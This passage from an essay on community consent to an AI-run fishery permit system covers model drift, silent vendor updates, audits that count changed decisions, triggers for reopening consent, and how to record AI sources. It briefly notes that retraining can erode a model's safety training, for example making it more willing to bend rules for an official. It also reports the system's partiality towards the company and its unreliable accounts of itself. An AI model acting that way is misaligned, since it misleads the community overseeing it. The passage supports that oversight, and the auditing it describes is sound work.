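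A refusal also applies to a particular proposal at a particular time. The Working Group allows a company to return with a changed proposal, but the people decide whether and how soon it may do so. A company that releases a new version of its software every three months could present each one as a new proposal, and the people could reply that they won't consider another for two years.

The right to withdraw is of little use if nobody else can still run the fishery. The company should therefore supply a full copy of the permit records every month, in a form a clerk can use without the company's software. The elders could keep dividing up two or three stretches themselves each season, so that younger people learn how it is done. The company should also pay a year's wages for river wardens into a fund at the start, because it will have little reason to pay once the people have told it to leave.

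### When the model changes

A community may vote on one system and end up with another. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens when a company uses a developer's model over the internet. In version drift, the developer keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the developer replaces or removes the model behind the same name. The developer decides on either change alone. Afterwards, an earlier audit no longer describes the system in use, and a reader can't tell this from the audit report itself.

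An update meant to improve one part of a model's behavior can change another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that further training on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. So an update that improves the model's grasp of the community's language might also make it more willing to bend the rules for an official.

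Users may not even hear about the change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o evaluated other AI agents. An effect of the evaluation appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight in June, although the GPT-4o version had the same name and date. The paper's explanation is that OpenAI had silently updated the model, but this is an inference from a single case, and the paper includes no confirmation from OpenAI. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small study done by hand, a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security test the next. Either a silent change or ordinary variation between answers could explain that result.

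Some updates make little difference. *Auditing a Moving Target* mentions a study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions. The company could reasonably argue that most updates are routine maintenance and that holding an assembly for each one would wear people out.

The people can decide which updates matter by counting the decisions each one changes. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh set, and measuring the share on which their decisions differ. Suppose the auditor keeps 500 old applications. When she runs the old version on them twice, five decisions, or 1%, differ between the runs. The new version's decisions differ from the old one's on 20, or 4%. The update therefore accounts for roughly three percentage points, which would be about 600 of the system's 20,000 decisions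 a year.

The overall refusal rate could hide changes to individual decisions. If the update turns 11 permits into refusals and nine refusals into permits, the rate rises by only 0.4 points. The auditor should also look at who is affected. If eight of the 11 new refusals went to families at the river mouth, the update would matter to them even if the total was small.

A count of changed decisions still doesn't detect a worse explanation for the same refusal, as *RADE* acknowledges. It can also miss unfair treatment that moves to a stage nobody is testing. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes how ride-sharing platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger's request. After that change, Mejia and Parker (2021) no longer found discrimination when drivers received requests, but did find it when drivers cancelled rides they had accepted. A permit system could likewise stop refusing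 one family more often than others but start making it wait longer.

The system's statements about itself go out of date when the audit does. Suppose it told the assembly in March that it would rarely close the upper river, and the company replaced the model in June. The March statement would then describe a system that no longer makes the decisions. The new model would have to answer the same questions, and the experts would have to repeat their checks, because retraining can change the behaviour a model has described.

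### What should reopen the decision

The company should have to announce every update 60 days ahead and keep the old version running until the auditor has compared the two versions. It could install an urgent security fix at once, as long as the auditor compares them within a week. It also needs a contract that stops the developer from changing the model without notice. If the developer won't agree to that, the company should use a model it can run on its own computers.

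| Event | What follows |
|---|---|
| The company wants to change the system's aim, the data it collects or who may see them | No change unless the full assembly consents |
| The company wants to use a different underlying model | The auditor repeats her tests, then the full assembly decides |
| An update changes more than 2% of decisions beyond the usual variation | The old version stays in use until the full assembly decides |
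| An update changes fewer decisions, but mostly for one group of families | Those families can call an assembly |
| A result in the register crosses its threshold, or an unexpected harm appears | An assembly within 60 days; the elders' rules apply meanwhile if waiting could do lasting damage |
| The company breaks a condition, for example by sharing catch records | Immediate suspension |
| The developer withdraws the model | The elders' rules apply until the people choose what to do |
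| Three years have passed | Consent lapses unless the people renew it |

The figures are examples, and the people may prefer others. The last row goes further than the UN guidance, which calls for review points but not for consent to lapse. Under that row, consent lapses by default because people get used to a system, and objecting to one already in place takes more effort than letting it continue. When consent lapses, the company has to make its case again, with three years of results in the register.

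### What the record of consent should say about its sources

Under the guidance, the record should show who took part, how they received the information and the evidence that they understood it. It should also describe the people's own process, the concerns they raised and how they were resolved, and the decision with its conditions. The people choose how to confirm it, by signature or otherwise. The Working Group warns that falsified attendance lists are common, so outsiders must be able to verify the record. Names can stay confidential where people risk reprisals.

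When an AI system has helped to inform the people, the record needs more detail about each source. An entry for the company's system might read as follows:

- **Identity:** the model's name and exact version, the developer, the dates of the sessions, and a copy of the company's instructions and the file the system used.
- **Role:** it conveyed the survey and the contract, and answered 40 questions about itself; it made no recommendation.
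- **Checks:** experts checked 31 of the 40 answers and found four wrong; its partiality towards the company was 0.10; its predictions of its own behaviour were no better than its predictions for AI in general.
- **Use:** the people relied on the 27 answers that passed, and on none of the others.
- **Expiry:** its answers about itself lapse with any change to the model or its instructions.

The record should have similar entries for the other models, the auditor and the fisheries scientist, including who paid them. It should also include an elder's account of an earlier drought, if she agrees.

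These entries make it possible to reopen part of a decision without starting over. Suppose the scientist discovers in year 2 that the ministry's survey counted one stretch of the river twice. The people can then look up which answers, forecasts and conditions relied on the survey. The catch limits would need a new decision, but the rules on who may see the permit records could stand.
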